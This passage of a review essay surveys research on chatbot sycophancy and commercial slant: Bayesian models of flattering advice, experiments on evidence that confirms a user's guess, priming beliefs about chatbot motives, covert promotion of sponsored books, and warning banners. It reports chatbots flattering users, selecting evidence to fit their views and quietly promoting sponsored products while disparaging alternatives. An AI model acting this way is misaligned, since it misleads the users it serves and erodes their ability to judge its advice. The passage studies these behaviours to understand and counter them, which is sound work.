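Suppose the owner expects monthly sales of $30,000 and her more pessimistic partner expects $10,000. The AI's honest estimate is $18,000, but it adds $4,000 for her and subtracts $4,000 for him, so she hears $22,000 and he hears $14,000. If both know about these adjustments, they can work back to $18,000. If each averages that with their own estimate, they end up at $24,000 and $14,000, which halves the gap between them from $20,000 to $10,000. If neither knows, they average in the figures they heard and end up at $26,000 and $12,000, which narrows the gap only to $14,000.

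In this model, a slant does harm only when the user is uncertain of its size. That uncertainty acts as extra noise, so the user has to give the advice less weight. The model also fits the convergence in Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, which was weaker among people who seldom used AI and mostly disappeared when the researchers roughly doubled the slant, to more than people would be used to. But the researchers offer the model to reconcile results they already had, so the fit isn't independent evidence for it.

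### Evidence that fits the user's idea

In the models discussed so far, the truth influences the adviser's answers. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026) analyzes a chatbot that gives evidence based only on what the user already thinks.

The user in this model has seen a little evidence and assigns probabilities to several hypotheses. She picks one at random, in proportion to those probabilities, and tells the chatbot. An unbiased chatbot would ignore her choice and give her an example drawn from the world, and over many rounds she would approach the truth. The sycophantic chatbot gives her an example of the kind she would see if her hypothesis were true. She treats it as an ordinary observation and updates her probabilities by Bayes' rule.

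Suppose the owner thinks there is a 60% chance her street has mostly morning trade and a 40% chance it has mostly evening trade. She tells the chatbot that it is one or the other, and the chatbot responds with a story about a similar street. If her street has mostly morning trade, three out of four such stories would be about morning customers. If it has mostly evening trade, only one in four would be. A morning story therefore raises her belief in morning trade from 60% to 82%, and an evening story lowers it to 33%.

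She will hear a morning story 55% of the time (0.6 × 0.75 + 0.4 × 0.25). Her average belief after one story is then 0.55 × 82% + 0.45 × 33%, which is 60%, the same as her starting belief. Batista and Griffiths prove that this holds in general. The chance of hearing any given story is also the denominator in Bayes' rule, so the two cancel in the average and leave the starting belief.

Individual owners don't stay at 60%, however. Each story makes one hypothesis seem likelier to the owner, so she is more likely to state that one next time and hear another story that fits it. Out of 100 such owners, about 60 would end up nearly certain of morning trade and 40 nearly certain of evening trade, whatever their street was like. Their only mistake is to treat the stories as evidence about their street, so this can happen to owners who are neither lazy nor prone to wishful thinking. An owner who knew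 how the chatbot chose its stories would realize that she could have heard the same ones on either kind of street, and would stay at 60%.

#### Testing the model with a number puzzle

Batista and Griffiths tested this prediction on 557 people recruited online, using a version of psychologist Peter Wason's 1960 number puzzle. Participants saw 2-4-6 and had to work out the rule behind the sequence. People tend to guess a rule that is too narrow, such as "goes up by two". Here the rule was only that all three numbers are even. In each of three rounds, participants guessed the rule and rated from 0 to 100 how likely their guess was to be right. Between rounds, a chatbot running GPT-5.1 gave them a new sequence.

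| How the chatbot chose sequences | Found the rule | Average change in confidence |
|---|---|---|
| At random from even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 points |
| To break the participant's guess | 14.1% | −20.6 points |
| To fit the participant's guess | 8.4% | +9.5 points |
| However it liked (no instructions on choosing) | 5.9% | +5.4 points |

A fifth version, which the researchers told to praise participants but not how to choose sequences, led 11.8% to the rule.

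The ordinary chatbot left people slightly more confident, though almost all of them were wrong. People who saw random sequences were five times as likely to find the rule. Random sequences also seem to have worked better than deliberate counterexamples. That may be because a counterexample such as 2-8-14 rules out "goes up by two" but still fits "rising even numbers", while a random sequence can rule out several wrong guesses at once.

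The evidence is stronger on confidence than on discovery. In the comparison closest to the theory, discovery rates differed by only 5.7 points between people whose sequences fit their guesses and people whose sequences contradicted them, which could be chance (p = 0.14). The large advantage of random sequences came from an exploratory analysis. In the random group, 16.1% gave no final confidence rating, compared with 1.8% of those whose sequences fit their guesses, and this uneven dropout may have affected the averages. Batista and Griffiths also note that the puzzle was abstract and had low stakes.

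The sampling model describes an extreme case, in which no information about the world reaches the user. Conlon and Schwardmann's chatbot was less extreme, which may be why it made people slightly more accurate. A user therefore needs to know how much a chatbot's selection of evidence depends on what she has told it, and she can't work that out just from knowing that it is optimized to please her.

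### How checking changes what a company gains from flattery

These models assume flattery from the start. Cheng and Reshidi (2026), in *AI Sycophancy from Surprise-Based Verification*, ask when a company would choose to build a chatbot that flatters users even if the company earned nothing from the chatbot's agreement.

In their setup, a company advertises how accurate its model is, for instance at graduate-level mathematics. The user has a question about something else and doesn't know whether the model is less accurate there. The company knows what answer she expects and expects the same one. The model gets noisy evidence about the answer. Its honest estimate lies between her expectation and that evidence, and is closer to the evidence when the model is more accurate.

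The company decides in advance how a model that is less accurate than advertised turns its honest estimates into answers, and the user knows this policy. After hearing an answer, she may check it and learn the truth. The company wants only to make her as confident as possible that the model is as accurate as advertised.

Suppose the café owner expects monthly sales of $30,000, with a standard deviation of $10,000, and the evidence points to $20,000. In Cheng and Reshidi's numerical example, a model as accurate as advertised moves 97% of the way from the user's expectation to the evidence, and the less accurate one moves 30%. Their honest answers would be $20,300 and $27,000. Applying Cheng and Reshidi's formulas to the less accurate model gives the following:

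| How often the user checks | The company's best answer |
|---|---|
| Never | $24,600 |
| A quarter of the time, whatever the answer | $26,400 |
| Every time | $26,800 |
| Rarely if the answer is close to $30,000, rising to a quarter of the time if it is far away | More than $27,000 |

In the first three rows, the company exaggerates by moving the answer farther from what the owner expects than the model's honest estimate. An accurate model relies more on its evidence and gives bolder answers, so cautious answers suggest an inaccurate model. The company therefore wants its less accurate model to give bolder answers than its honest estimates. Checking limits this exaggeration, because an exaggerated answer tends to be farther from the truth. But a very small exaggeration adds almost nothing to the errors a check reveals and still makes the model look more accurate. So even when the user checks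 every answer, the company's best policy is to exaggerate a little.

In the last row, the user checks surprising answers more often, and the company does better by moving the answer toward what she expects. A check hurts the less accurate model even when it answers honestly, because its honest answers tend to be farther from the truth than an accurate model's. Moving an answer slightly toward her expectation immediately makes a check less likely and adds very little error. In Cheng and Reshidi's example, the best policy moves about 85% of answers toward the user's expectation and exaggerates the rest.

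When checking rises with surprise, that happens only if the rise is steep enough or the advertised accuracy is high enough. But Cheng and Reshidi also prove that honest reporting is never the company's best policy, no matter how the user checks.

This matters for incentive theories because the motive is the same in every row. A user who correctly believes that the company wants to look reliable still doesn't know whether to adjust the answer toward her own view or away from it. To decide, she would also need to know how other users check answers, because the company sets its policy for all of them.

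In this model, a surprising answer is more likely to have come from an accurate chatbot, so a user who only wants a good estimate has the least reason to check surprising answers. Checking them makes sense when the user has more at stake than a good estimate, for example when the owner's partner would blame her for an error only if the chatbot had talked her out of their original plan.

#### What the result assumes

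The answers have to be estimates on a scale. Earlier work by Gentzkow and Shapiro found that when an answer can only be yes or no, a source can look better by conforming to what its audience already believes, even without any difference in checking. A verdict on whether a plan is sound resembles their setting more than a sales forecast does.

Cheng and Reshidi also assume that a check reveals the exact truth and that the company knows how accurate its model is on each topic. They treat how the user checks as fixed, although she knows the company's policy and might check differently because of it. Their theory shows that sycophancy could arise without any reward for agreement, but it is not evidence that a company has trained a chatbot this way. The documented case of GPT-4o did involve a reward for users' approval.

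### What these models leave out

#### Users don't know the rates

To interpret the adviser's approval, the café owner needed to know how often it approves sound plans and how often it approves unsound ones. No chatbot comes with these numbers. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) makes a similar point about the reverse problem of how far a chatbot should move toward what a user says. Bayes' rule would give the answer if we knew how informative the user was, but in ordinary conversation we usually don't.

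She could try to learn the rates as she goes. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) simulates a user who does this perfectly. She starts undecided between a true claim and a false one. In each round she voices an opinion, and the chatbot mentions one of two pieces of evidence. When it flatters her, it reports whatever best supports that opinion, whether or not it is true. Otherwise it reports a true piece of evidence at random. The researchers ran 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds at each rate of flattery and counted how often she became 99% sure of the false claim.

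A user who assumed that the chatbot was impartial went wrong more often the more it flattered, up to half of the time when it always flattered. A user who knew that it might flatter, but not how often, went wrong much less often. She still did worse than with an impartial chatbot when it flattered in 10% to 50% of rounds. At higher rates, she could easily detect the flattery and stopped relying on the chatbot.

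The informed user was more vulnerable to a chatbot that could only choose among true facts than to the one that made things up, probably because selecting true facts leaves fewer signs of flattery.

The paper's title suggests more danger to informed users than its model implies. Someone who starts undecided and updates correctly has at most a 1 in 99 chance of ever becoming 99% sure of the false claim, averaged over the rates of flattery she considers possible. Chandra and colleagues respond that even a small increase in risk matters when a billion people use chatbots. Real people also can't do these calculations, and most of them rarely find out whether the chatbot was right.

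Without feedback, people have to compare a source's answers with their own judgment. *The Temporal Dynamics of Belief-based Updating of Epistemic Trust* (2019) describes a model by the philosopher Erik Olsson in which people revise their belief in a claim and their trust in its source together. Suppose the owner is 80% sure that her plan is sound. She thinks the chatbot is either a good judge that is right 90% of the time or no better than a coin toss, and that the two are equally likely. If it approves the plan, her confidence that it is a good judge rises from 50% to 60%, and if it rejects the plan, her confidence falls to 34%. This is reasonable if the chatbot is merely fallible. If it flatters her, she should give its criticism more weight than its praise, but updating this way makes her trust it more when it praises the plan and less when it criticizes it.

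*Ideological Bias and Trust in Information Sources* (Gentzkow, Wong and Zhang, 2024) models how people come to trust news media when they know their own reasoning is imprecise but assume it is unbiased. If someone's judgment correlates with the truth at only 0.1, even a perfect source will correlate with their judgment at only 0.1. An inaccurate source that shares a slight bias of theirs can match their judgment just as well, and so seem just as accurate. The weaker people's own judgment is, the more a small bias can distort their trust.

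#### The rates differ by topic

Even an accurate average of how often a chatbot approves bad work could mislead a user, because the rate may vary by type of work. Suppose a chatbot approves 95% of good spreadsheets and poems, but also 30% of bad spreadsheets and 90% of bad poems. If the work is equally likely to be good or bad, the chatbot's approval should raise a user's confidence that it is good from 50% to 76% for a spreadsheet, but only to 51% for a poem. A user who discounted both approvals by the average would trust the chatbot too little on spreadsheets and too much on poems.

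Measurements suggest that sycophancy can vary widely between topics and models. *PARROT* (2025), a benchmark that tests whether models give in to wrong claims, found that they did so 94% of the time on international law and 43% on elementary mathematics. Rates also differed between models by a factor of up to 20, with GPT-5 giving in 4% of the time. Cheng and Reshidi cite the difference between topics as something their theory can explain. In their theory, sycophancy depends on how accurate the chatbot is on the topic, and fades when it is either almost as accurate as advertised or almost useless. But law and mathematics differ in many other ways, so the benchmark doesn't test that explanation.

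Sycophancy also varies by topic in personal advice. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) examined a sample of conversations with its chatbot, Claude. An automatic classifier found sycophancy in 9% of the conversations in which people sought guidance, according to a passage that Willison (2026) quotes. The figure was 25% for conversations about relationships and 38% for those about spirituality. A user can't put these figures straight into Bayes' rule, because they are shares of conversations and don't show how often Claude agrees with people who are wrong.

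#### Feeling understood is not a belief

In all these models, advice matters only because it changes what someone believes about the world. People also want comfort and respect, and a chatbot can provide these without changing any belief. In Naveed and Fain's study, people liked the objective chatbot less, but how often they changed their opinions didn't differ significantly between versions. In Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, the share of arguments on the user's side predicted people's choices better than flattering language did.

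The distinction also complicates the advice to heed disagreement. Cheng and colleagues point out that when someone writes "I think I did something wrong", the chatbot may reply that they did nothing wrong. This reply contradicts the person's stated belief but flatters them. A user who had learned to discount agreement and heed disagreement would give it extra weight. To apply the rule correctly, she has to consider which answer she wanted to hear, which may differ from the opinion she expressed.

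## Experiments that tell people a chatbot's motives or values

Researchers have tested how beliefs about a chatbot affect people by giving everyone the same chatbot and changing only the description of its motives, values or role. They have run similar experiments with sponsors. The descriptions often changed what people thought of the chatbot and sometimes changed how much of its text they used. But most of these experiments didn't separate right advice from wrong advice, so they can't show whether anyone relied on the chatbot more appropriately.

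### A caring chatbot or a manipulative one

Pataranutaporn, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Influencing human–AI interaction by priming beliefs about AI can increase perceived trustworthiness*, asked 310 people to try a chatbot for mental health support and decide whether they would recommend it to a friend. Beforehand, they told one group that the chatbot had no motives, another that it cared about users' well-being, and a third that it was manipulative. Scientific American's *The Assumptions You Bring into Conversation with an AI Bot* reports that the third group heard that the chatbot would act nice only to sell a service. This description is an incentive theory, although a cruder one than most users hold.

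About half of the participants talked to a chatbot based on GPT-3, an early large language model. The rest talked to a version of ELIZA, a program from the 1960s that follows fixed rules.

People were more likely to believe the positive description than the negative one. According to MIT News' *Is AI in the eye of the beholder?*, 88% of the "caring" group and 79% of the "no motives" group believed what the researchers had told them, compared with 44% of the "manipulative" group. Liu suggested that the negative description had made people form their own opinion.

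The descriptions also changed people's ratings of the GPT-3 chatbot, on a scale from 1 to 7:

| | "Caring" | "No motives" | "Manipulative" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is trustworthy | 5.13 | 4.59 | 3.81 |
| Is empathetic | 5.24 | 4.15 | 3.88 |
| Gave effective mental health advice | 4.52 | 3.65 | 3.58 |
| Would recommend to a friend | 4.83 | 3.89 | 3.83 |

Calling the chatbot manipulative lowered trust compared with saying it had no motives, but it hardly changed what people thought of the advice or whether they would recommend the chatbot. So a drop in trust doesn't necessarily mean that people think less of the advice. With ELIZA, average trust was about 2 in all three groups, so a kind description evidently doesn't raise trust in a chatbot that people find useless.

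The researchers also used software to score how positive each message was. When people concluded that the GPT-3 chatbot was manipulative, both their messages and its replies became more negative as the conversation went on. When people concluded that it was caring, its replies became slightly more positive according to one of two scoring methods, but their messages didn't change. MIT News describes this as a feedback loop, in which people's beliefs affect how they write and the chatbot replies in a similar tone.

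If that is right, people's beliefs about a chatbot's incentives can create the evidence that seems to support them. A suspicious user might write curtly, get a colder reply and take it as confirmation. But this analysis grouped people by what they concluded, not by the description they had received, so a bad conversation could also have led someone to decide that the chatbot was manipulative.

The researchers did not mark any advice in the experiment as right or wrong, so nobody can calculate discrimination from it. A person in the "manipulative" group who trusted the chatbot less might have rejected bad advice, good advice or neither.

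### Showing people an AI's values

In *Framing an AI with Values Reduces AI Reliance in AI-supported Writing Tasks*, Gao, Meltzoff and colleagues (2026) measured how 149 people in India and the United States used an AI's writing suggestions. Participants wrote two short pieces while the AI suggested up to ten words at a time. They pressed Tab to accept a suggestion or kept typing to ignore it. The first piece was about a favorite food or festival. The second was either a piece about a favorite public figure or an email asking a boss for two weeks' leave.

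To give the AI some values, the researchers asked OpenAI's GPT-4o 15 questions from the World Values Survey, an international opinion survey, at least ten times each. They showed the typical answers as bar charts, in which, for example, family, friends and work were very important to the AI and politics was not important at all. GPT-4o also wrote the suggestions.

| What people did before writing | Participants | Share of their text that came from the AI |
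|---|---|---|
| Did not see the AI's values | 40 | 36.4% |
| Saw the AI's values | 39 | 23.8% |
| Answered the same questions, then saw the AI's values | 34 | 29.7% |
| Answered the same questions, then saw the AI's values beside their own | 36 | 32.2% |

Gao and colleagues report that seeing the values reduced the AI's share by a relative average of about 20% (seven or eight percentage points). They had expected the comparison with people's own values to have the largest effect, but it had the smallest. They suggest that the comparison may have made the AI seem more like a person, or reduced people's values to something too simple to take seriously.

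The result is less certain than the headline figure suggests. Only the group that saw the values without first answering the questions differed significantly from the group that didn't see them, and a test across all four groups found no significant difference (p = 0.127). The significance test also treated each person's two texts as independent, as its degrees of freedom show. People who relied on the AI in one text probably tended to do so in the other, which would make the evidence weaker than the reported p-value suggests.

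The difference was at least in the same direction in both countries. Among Indians, the AI's share was 51% in the group that didn't see the values and 36% in the group that only saw them. Among Americans, it was 22% and 11%. About 60% of the texts from the group that only saw the values also included individual details, compared with 39% in the group that didn't see them. One participant described a cornbread recipe that most of the women in a small town would have done anything to get. The emails to the boss stayed vague in every group.

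But knowing the AI's values gave people little help in deciding which suggestions to reject. Gao and colleagues had GPT-4o compare all 21,557 suggestions with each of the 15 displayed values. For every value, most suggestions were neutral, from 65% for the importance of leisure to 99.8% for respect for authority, and contradictions were rare. Someone who disagreed with the AI about religion, for example, would have found almost no suggestions to object to for that reason.

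Among people who saw the charts, those whose values were further from the AI's used less of its text. They may have judged the text by its source, since the suggestions gave them little else to judge it by. But the analysis didn't account for country, and Indians used far more AI text than Americans, so cultural differences could also explain the pattern.

The experiment therefore shows that people relied less on the AI, but not whether they relied on it more appropriately. To apply the discrimination test, the researchers would have had to mark each suggestion as good or bad, for instance by asking the writer afterward whether it was true of their family's festival. Less AI text may well improve a personal story, because only the writer knows what happened. That argument is weaker for an email to the boss, where a stock phrase may be what the writer needs.

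### A machine, a tool or a companion

A description can also imply a motive by giving the chatbot a role. For example, people expect a companion to be on their side, which they don't usually expect of a tool. In *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute*, Chen, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested three such roles using videos of under five minutes. One video explained how language models produce text, another explained which tasks they suit, and the third presented them as potential companions. A fourth group watched no video.

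In the first experiment, with 470 Americans, the companion video made people credit language models with more mental capacities, such as having intentions, but it didn't make them more trusting. People who watched the tool video trusted the models' answers more (4.77 on a seven-point scale) than people who watched the companion video (4.31).

The second experiment measured reliance. After the videos, 604 people answered eight hard factual questions, each with two possible answers, and saw a response to each from a fictitious chatbot called Theta. Half of Theta's answers were right and half were wrong. Half of the right answers and half of the wrong ones also contradicted themselves. For example, one question was whether people can scuba dive at the sunken city of Port Royal, and a contradictory answer was that they can but that the authorities have banned it.

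The role made almost no difference to how often people gave the same answer as Theta:

| Video | Agreement with Theta |
|---|---|
| None | 75.8% |
| Machine | 75.1% |
| Tool | 74.4% |
| Companion | 76.6% |

Because Theta gave both right and wrong answers, this experiment allows something close to the discrimination test. Across all groups, people agreed with 70.7% of its right answers and 79.7% of its wrong ones, a discrimination of −9 points. The difference could be due to chance (p = 0.056), or to questions whose wrong answers sounded more plausible. Agreement also overstates reliance a little, because some people would have given the same answer anyway.

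Chen and colleagues' main analysis tested whether the videos changed how often people agreed with Theta when it contradicted itself. People who watched the machine video agreed with it 57% of the time in those cases, compared with 62% across all groups. When Theta didn't contradict itself, their agreement was about average. The analysis didn't test whether any video changed the gap between right and wrong answers, because the researchers had chosen questions that few people could answer.

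Chen and colleagues interpret this as a sign that the machine video might keep people vigilant. Being wary of self-contradicting answers couldn't help much in this experiment, because those answers were right exactly as often as consistent ones. It would help in ordinary use if contradictory answers are wrong more often, which seems plausible. The video gave people no reason to doubt a false answer that was consistent, and people who watched it accepted most consistent answers, whether right or wrong.

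#### When an organization stands behind the adviser

A bank's or hospital's chatbot represents the organization, a role its users didn't choose. Customers might trust it because the organization is responsible for what it says, or distrust it because the organization has something to sell. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) reviews evidence on how people handle false information from such advisers. It reports no reliance figures of its own and finds that direct studies of these advisers in real settings are rare.

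The 18 studies in their table varied things like explanations, sources, politeness and warnings, but none varied the organization behind the adviser. Nearly all measured whether people relied on an answer, but few measured whether people had doubted it first or tried to check it.

Blanchard and colleagues point out that the organization that posts a disclaimer usually also advertises its chatbot as reliable, which can cancel out the disclaimer. They also cite earlier consumer research suggesting that thinking about persuasion doesn't always make people more skeptical, and that recognizing a seller's tactic can make the seller more believable if the tactic seems credible. For example, a bank customer who knows that the chatbot cites sources to win trust might still decide that the bank deserves trust because it has sources to cite.

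### Recommendations that someone paid for

Sponsorship is the most concrete motive a company can disclose, because it applies to a particular product. In a survey of 48 people in April 2025, *Ad Insertion in LLM-Generated Responses* (2026) found that 65% considered ads in chatbot answers unacceptable and 4% acceptable. Some worried that they wouldn't notice hidden ads.

An earlier experiment suggests that the worry is justified. Tang, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *GenAI Advertising*, gave 179 people a chatbot whose answers contained no ads, unlabeled ads or ads with a disclosure. Even with the disclosure, 49% didn't notice any ads. People rated the answers with unlabeled ads as more credible and helpful than answers without ads, while those who got the disclosure rated the chatbot as less trustworthy and more intrusive. These ratings don't show what people would choose. Very few people clicked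 on the disclosure, and several asked the chatbot about the ads instead.

#### What people chose

In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) asked 2,012 American e-book readers to choose a book from a catalog of 5,495. Participants expected to receive the book they chose. Some used an ordinary search page and others used a chatbot running one of five leading models. The researchers randomly designated one in five of the displayed books as "sponsored", so people choosing at random would have picked a sponsored book 20% of the time.

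| How people shopped | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search page with sponsored books first | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot with sponsored books first and neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot with instructions to promote sponsored books | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot with instructions to promote them without being noticed | 40.7% | 9.5% |

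The detection score is the share of the books a person named as promoted that really were promoted. People who noticed no bias scored zero. In the third group, only 22.3% noticed any bias. The labeled group's score looks oddly low, since labels on the screen identified the promoted books. Some people in that group may have seen the labels but not thought of an openly sponsored book as a sign of bias.

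The comparison between the third and fourth rows best isolates the effect of the disclosure, because the chatbot had the same instructions to persuade in both. The share of people choosing a sponsored book was 5.7 points lower with the warning and labels, which was not a significant difference. But a rough 95% interval, based on the published standard errors, runs from a fall of 12 points to a rise of 1, so the experiment can't rule out a useful effect. The researchers also ran the two conditions a few weeks apart. Most people still chose sponsored books after the warning, but it isn't safe to conclude that the warning did nothing.

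The chatbots' tactics help explain why a label isn't enough. They praised sponsored books and described the others flatly or with caveats. These put-downs predicted people's choices better than the praise did, though this is only a correlation, since the chatbots chose their own tactics in each conversation. A reader who sees a "Sponsored" label can discount the glowing description of that book, but the label doesn't warn her that the chatbot has been unfair to the other four, whose descriptions carry no label.

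After explaining the experiment, Salvi and colleagues let people reconsider whether to keep their book or take a dollar instead. In each group that a chatbot had tried to persuade, the share keeping the book fell by about five percentage points, from between 30% and 39%. The share fell just as much among people who had seen the labels, so they apparently learned something from the explanation that they had not learned from the labels.

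Some of that change was reasonable, because a slanted description had helped to sell them the book. But the share also fell by 3.2 points among people whose chatbot had described every book neutrally and only listed the sponsored ones first. Among people who had used the search page, which also listed sponsored books first, it fell by 1.2 points, which was not statistically significant. Learning about the motive seems to have made some chatbot users think less of a book they had chosen from neutral descriptions.

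The discrimination test doesn't apply here either, because the researchers assigned sponsorship at random. A sponsored book was as likely as any other to suit the reader, so choosing one wasn't an error. If the labels did reduce sponsored choices, they may have steered people away from good books as often as bad ones.

The results also don't carry over directly to ChatGPT's ads, which OpenAI says it keeps separate from the answers. That arrangement is closer to the second row, where sponsorship had little effect, than to the third. The third row shows how much would change if a company let sponsors influence its answers.

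#### Where people want the ad

Ai, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *LLMAdBench*, kept the answer and the ad the same but varied the ad's position. In 258 conversations, they put the ad before the answer, early in it, late in it or after it, with and without a sponsorship label. People compared the versions two at a time on six questions, making 18,576 judgments in all.

Participants tended to prefer versions in which the ad was harder to notice. Disclosing the ad with a label shifted their preference toward putting it at the end. However, the experiment measured preferences, not purchases. Even the question about clicks asked which ad people would click if they had to choose one.

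If a company tuned its ads to users' ratings, as chatbot makers tune answers, the preference for less noticeable ads could lead it to make its ads harder to spot. Putting a labeled ad at the end of an answer is one way to satisfy users without hiding who paid.

### What disclosure does to human advisers

Disclosure is the usual remedy for conflicts of interest among human experts such as doctors and brokers. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005) showed that it can backfire. People generally discounted biased advice too little even when they knew about the adviser's conflict. Disclosure could also make the advice worse, because advisers felt that being honest about the conflict gave them permission to exaggerate. They also expected listeners to discount what they said, which gave them another reason to exaggerate.

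An invented example shows how the two effects combine. Suppose a jar holds $20 in coins and an adviser earns more if the listener guesses high. Without disclosure, the adviser says $24 and the listener believes it, guessing $4 too high. With disclosure, the adviser says $30. The listener is now suspicious and subtracts $4, but the resulting guess of $26 is $6 too high instead of $4.

Disclosure reveals the direction of a slant but not its size. A listener would need to know the size to correct for the slant exactly, as in Conlon and Schwardmann's model.

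Later research partly supports the pessimistic view. In *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect*, Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2011) reported further studies of the two reasons advisers exaggerate. In *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, Deck and Tracy gave advisers a reputation to protect in an experiment on the value of coin jars. They report that mandatory disclosure can still make the problem worse, and may be unnecessary when advisers compete for clients. But competition can keep advisers honest only if clients find out who misled them, and the café owner might not learn that her plan was bad until she had spent her savings.

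Other experiments have found that disclosure helps. Cain and Banker (2020) argue in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?* that these experiments often make it unrealistically clear that the adviser is lying on purpose. Real bias is usually harder to recognize. That objection applies to chatbots too, since a chatbot can give a flattering assessment of a business plan without saying anything false.

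So far, chatbots don't seem to react to disclosure as the advisers did. In Salvi and colleagues' experiment, disclosure didn't lead to more slanted advice. The chatbots used almost the same tactics with labels as without them, except that they sometimes presented sponsorship as a sign of a book's quality. A language model has no guilt for disclosure to relieve, but if labels reduced sales, the company behind it could rewrite the chatbot's instructions or train it on whatever wording still sold books. An experiment that keeps the instructions fixed can't detect that response.

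### Should chatbots be introduced as salespeople?

In *Why do we Trust Chatbots?*, Gulati and Oliver (2026) propose thinking of chatbots as highly skilled salespeople instead of as assistants or companions. They argue that people trust chatbots for reasons that have little to do with reliability, such as fluent writing, quick replies and apparent empathy. Good salespeople win trust in similar ways, by listening and adapting to the customer. The organization that employs the salesperson or runs the chatbot sets the goals, which may conflict with the customer's. The paper argues for this description but doesn't test it.

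Comparing a chatbot to a salesperson has an advantage over a general statement that companies want money, because most people already know how to deal with salespeople. Someone buying a car may believe the salesperson about the size of the trunk but not about whether they need the bigger model. If people treated chatbots the same way, they would doubt recommendations that benefit the company and accept other answers as before, which could improve discrimination.

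It is less accurate as a description of current chatbots. Gulati and Oliver write that the organization's goals are rarely aligned with users' well-being, which is a stronger claim than the evidence supports. A company that sells subscriptions has some reason to give good advice, and even the slanted chatbot in Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment made people slightly more accurate.

The comparison also covers only some chatbot errors. If a chatbot gives the café owner a phone number for a supplier that doesn't exist, nobody profits, so asking who benefits won't help her notice the error. Flattery is a borderline case. She might not recognize praise for her plan as a sales pitch, because the chatbot isn't asking her to buy anything.

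Two of the experiments come close to testing the idea. Pataranutaporn and colleagues told people that a chatbot would be nice only to sell a service, and fewer than half concluded that it was manipulative. Trust fell, but people's opinion of the advice barely dropped. Salvi and colleagues warned people that a chatbot would promote certain products, as a salesperson would, and more than half still chose one of those products. Neither experiment used the word "salesperson", which might work better than "manipulative" because it is less accusatory. The school lesson on junk food marketing did change boys' cafeteria choices, but it did more than expose a motive.

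A proper test would need a shopping chatbot whose sponsored product is the best choice for the customer in half the tasks and a poor choice in the rest. Researchers would tell some people that the chatbot is an assistant and others that it is a salesperson. The salesperson description would help people tell these cases apart only if it put them off the product more when the product was a poor choice than when it was the best one.

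The test should also include questions where the company has nothing to gain, such as how to convert ounces to grams, to see whether people start rejecting those answers too. Salvi and colleagues' book catalog would be a good starting point because it already has sponsored products and real choices. It lacks only an independent measure of which books each reader would enjoy.

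## Experiments that warn people about flattery

Warning people about flattery is useful only if they would otherwise miss it, and many would. Participants who compared chatbot replies side by side often overlooked flattery, even when researchers had asked them to look for manipulation. They seem especially likely to miss agreement that comes without praise.

### What people notice unaided

In *Invisible Saboteurs*, Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues (2025) had 24 students debug two machine learning models, one for predicting people's income and one for predicting wine quality. The students knew the basic terms but were not fluent in the subject. Each model had four planted errors, such as training data in which one group outnumbered the other ten to one. The students used a different chatbot for each task. For both chatbots, another language model that had the solutions identified what the student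 had misunderstood. One chatbot then went along with the misunderstanding, and the other corrected it.

Students using the agreeable chatbot corrected fewer of their misconceptions and did worse at the task. The researchers classified 47.4% of interactions with it as over-reliance on unhelpful advice, compared with 3% for the other chatbot. Yet the students rated the two chatbots about equally helpful, reliable and enjoyable, and 71% said they noticed no difference.

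With only 24 people, the study could have missed a moderate difference in ratings. The researchers also gave the two chatbots a similar tone, so the students could tell them apart only by what they said about machine learning, which is hard for novices to judge. The café owner has the same difficulty when a chatbot calmly accepts her sales forecast.

In *Be Friendly, Not Friends*, Sun and Wang (2026) separated agreement from praise by having 224 Americans each discuss self-driving cars with one of four versions of a chatbot. The chatbot either took the participant's side or kept presenting both sides, and it either praised the participant or stayed neutral in tone. Participants then rated how authentic it had seemed, including whether it was "pretending something just to please its users", which is close to an incentive theory.

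| Perceived authenticity (1 to 7) | Took the participant's side | Presented both sides |
|---|---|---|
| With praise | 3.55 | 4.03 |
| In a neutral tone | 4.09 | 3.71 |

A chatbot seemed least authentic when it agreed with people and praised them, and most authentic when it agreed without praise. People also trusted a chatbot more when it seemed authentic. The overall pattern was statistically significant (p = 0.033), but judging by the published standard errors, neither row's difference would be convincing alone. People also rated the praising versions only slightly more complimentary than the neutral ones (4.97 versus 4.81).

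If the pattern holds, a company could make sycophancy harder to notice by removing a chatbot's compliments while letting it keep agreeing with users. Reddit users who recognized flattery by words such as "Fantastic" would lose their easiest clue.

In experiments by Rathje and colleagues, people saw sycophantic chatbots as unbiased and disagreeable ones as biased, according to PsyPost's *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are better than average*. Someone who thinks the facts support her view has little reason to suspect a chatbot of flattery when it agrees with her.

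### Four versions of the same conversation

*Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested warnings on 2,610 people who had been in a real conflict, for instance over excluding someone or getting involved in someone else's business. Each person discussed the conflict for eight turns with a version of GPT-4o instructed to treat the person's actions as reasonable, justified and morally acceptable.

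Everyone talked to the same chatbot, and only the banner above the conversation varied. One group saw no banner. Another saw "This chatbot is AI, not human." A third saw a sycophancy banner, which said they were talking to an AI that "may agree with and validate you even when you are wrong". The last group saw an impact banner, which added that this behavior had been shown to harm people's relationships and well-being.

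After the conversation, participants rated the chatbot and how right they had been in the conflict. They also said whether they should apologize, do something to make things better, or change something about themselves. Together, these answers measured their intent to repair the conflict. The table gives differences from the group without a banner, in standard deviations (Cohen's d), with 95% confidence intervals.

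| | AI banner | Sycophancy banner | Impact banner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in the chatbot's morals | No detectable change | −0.18 | −0.16 |
| Trust in its performance | No detectable change | −0.11 | −0.11 |
| Perceived objectivity | No detectable change | −0.11 | −0.11 |
| Willingness to use it again | No detectable change | −0.15 | −0.11 |
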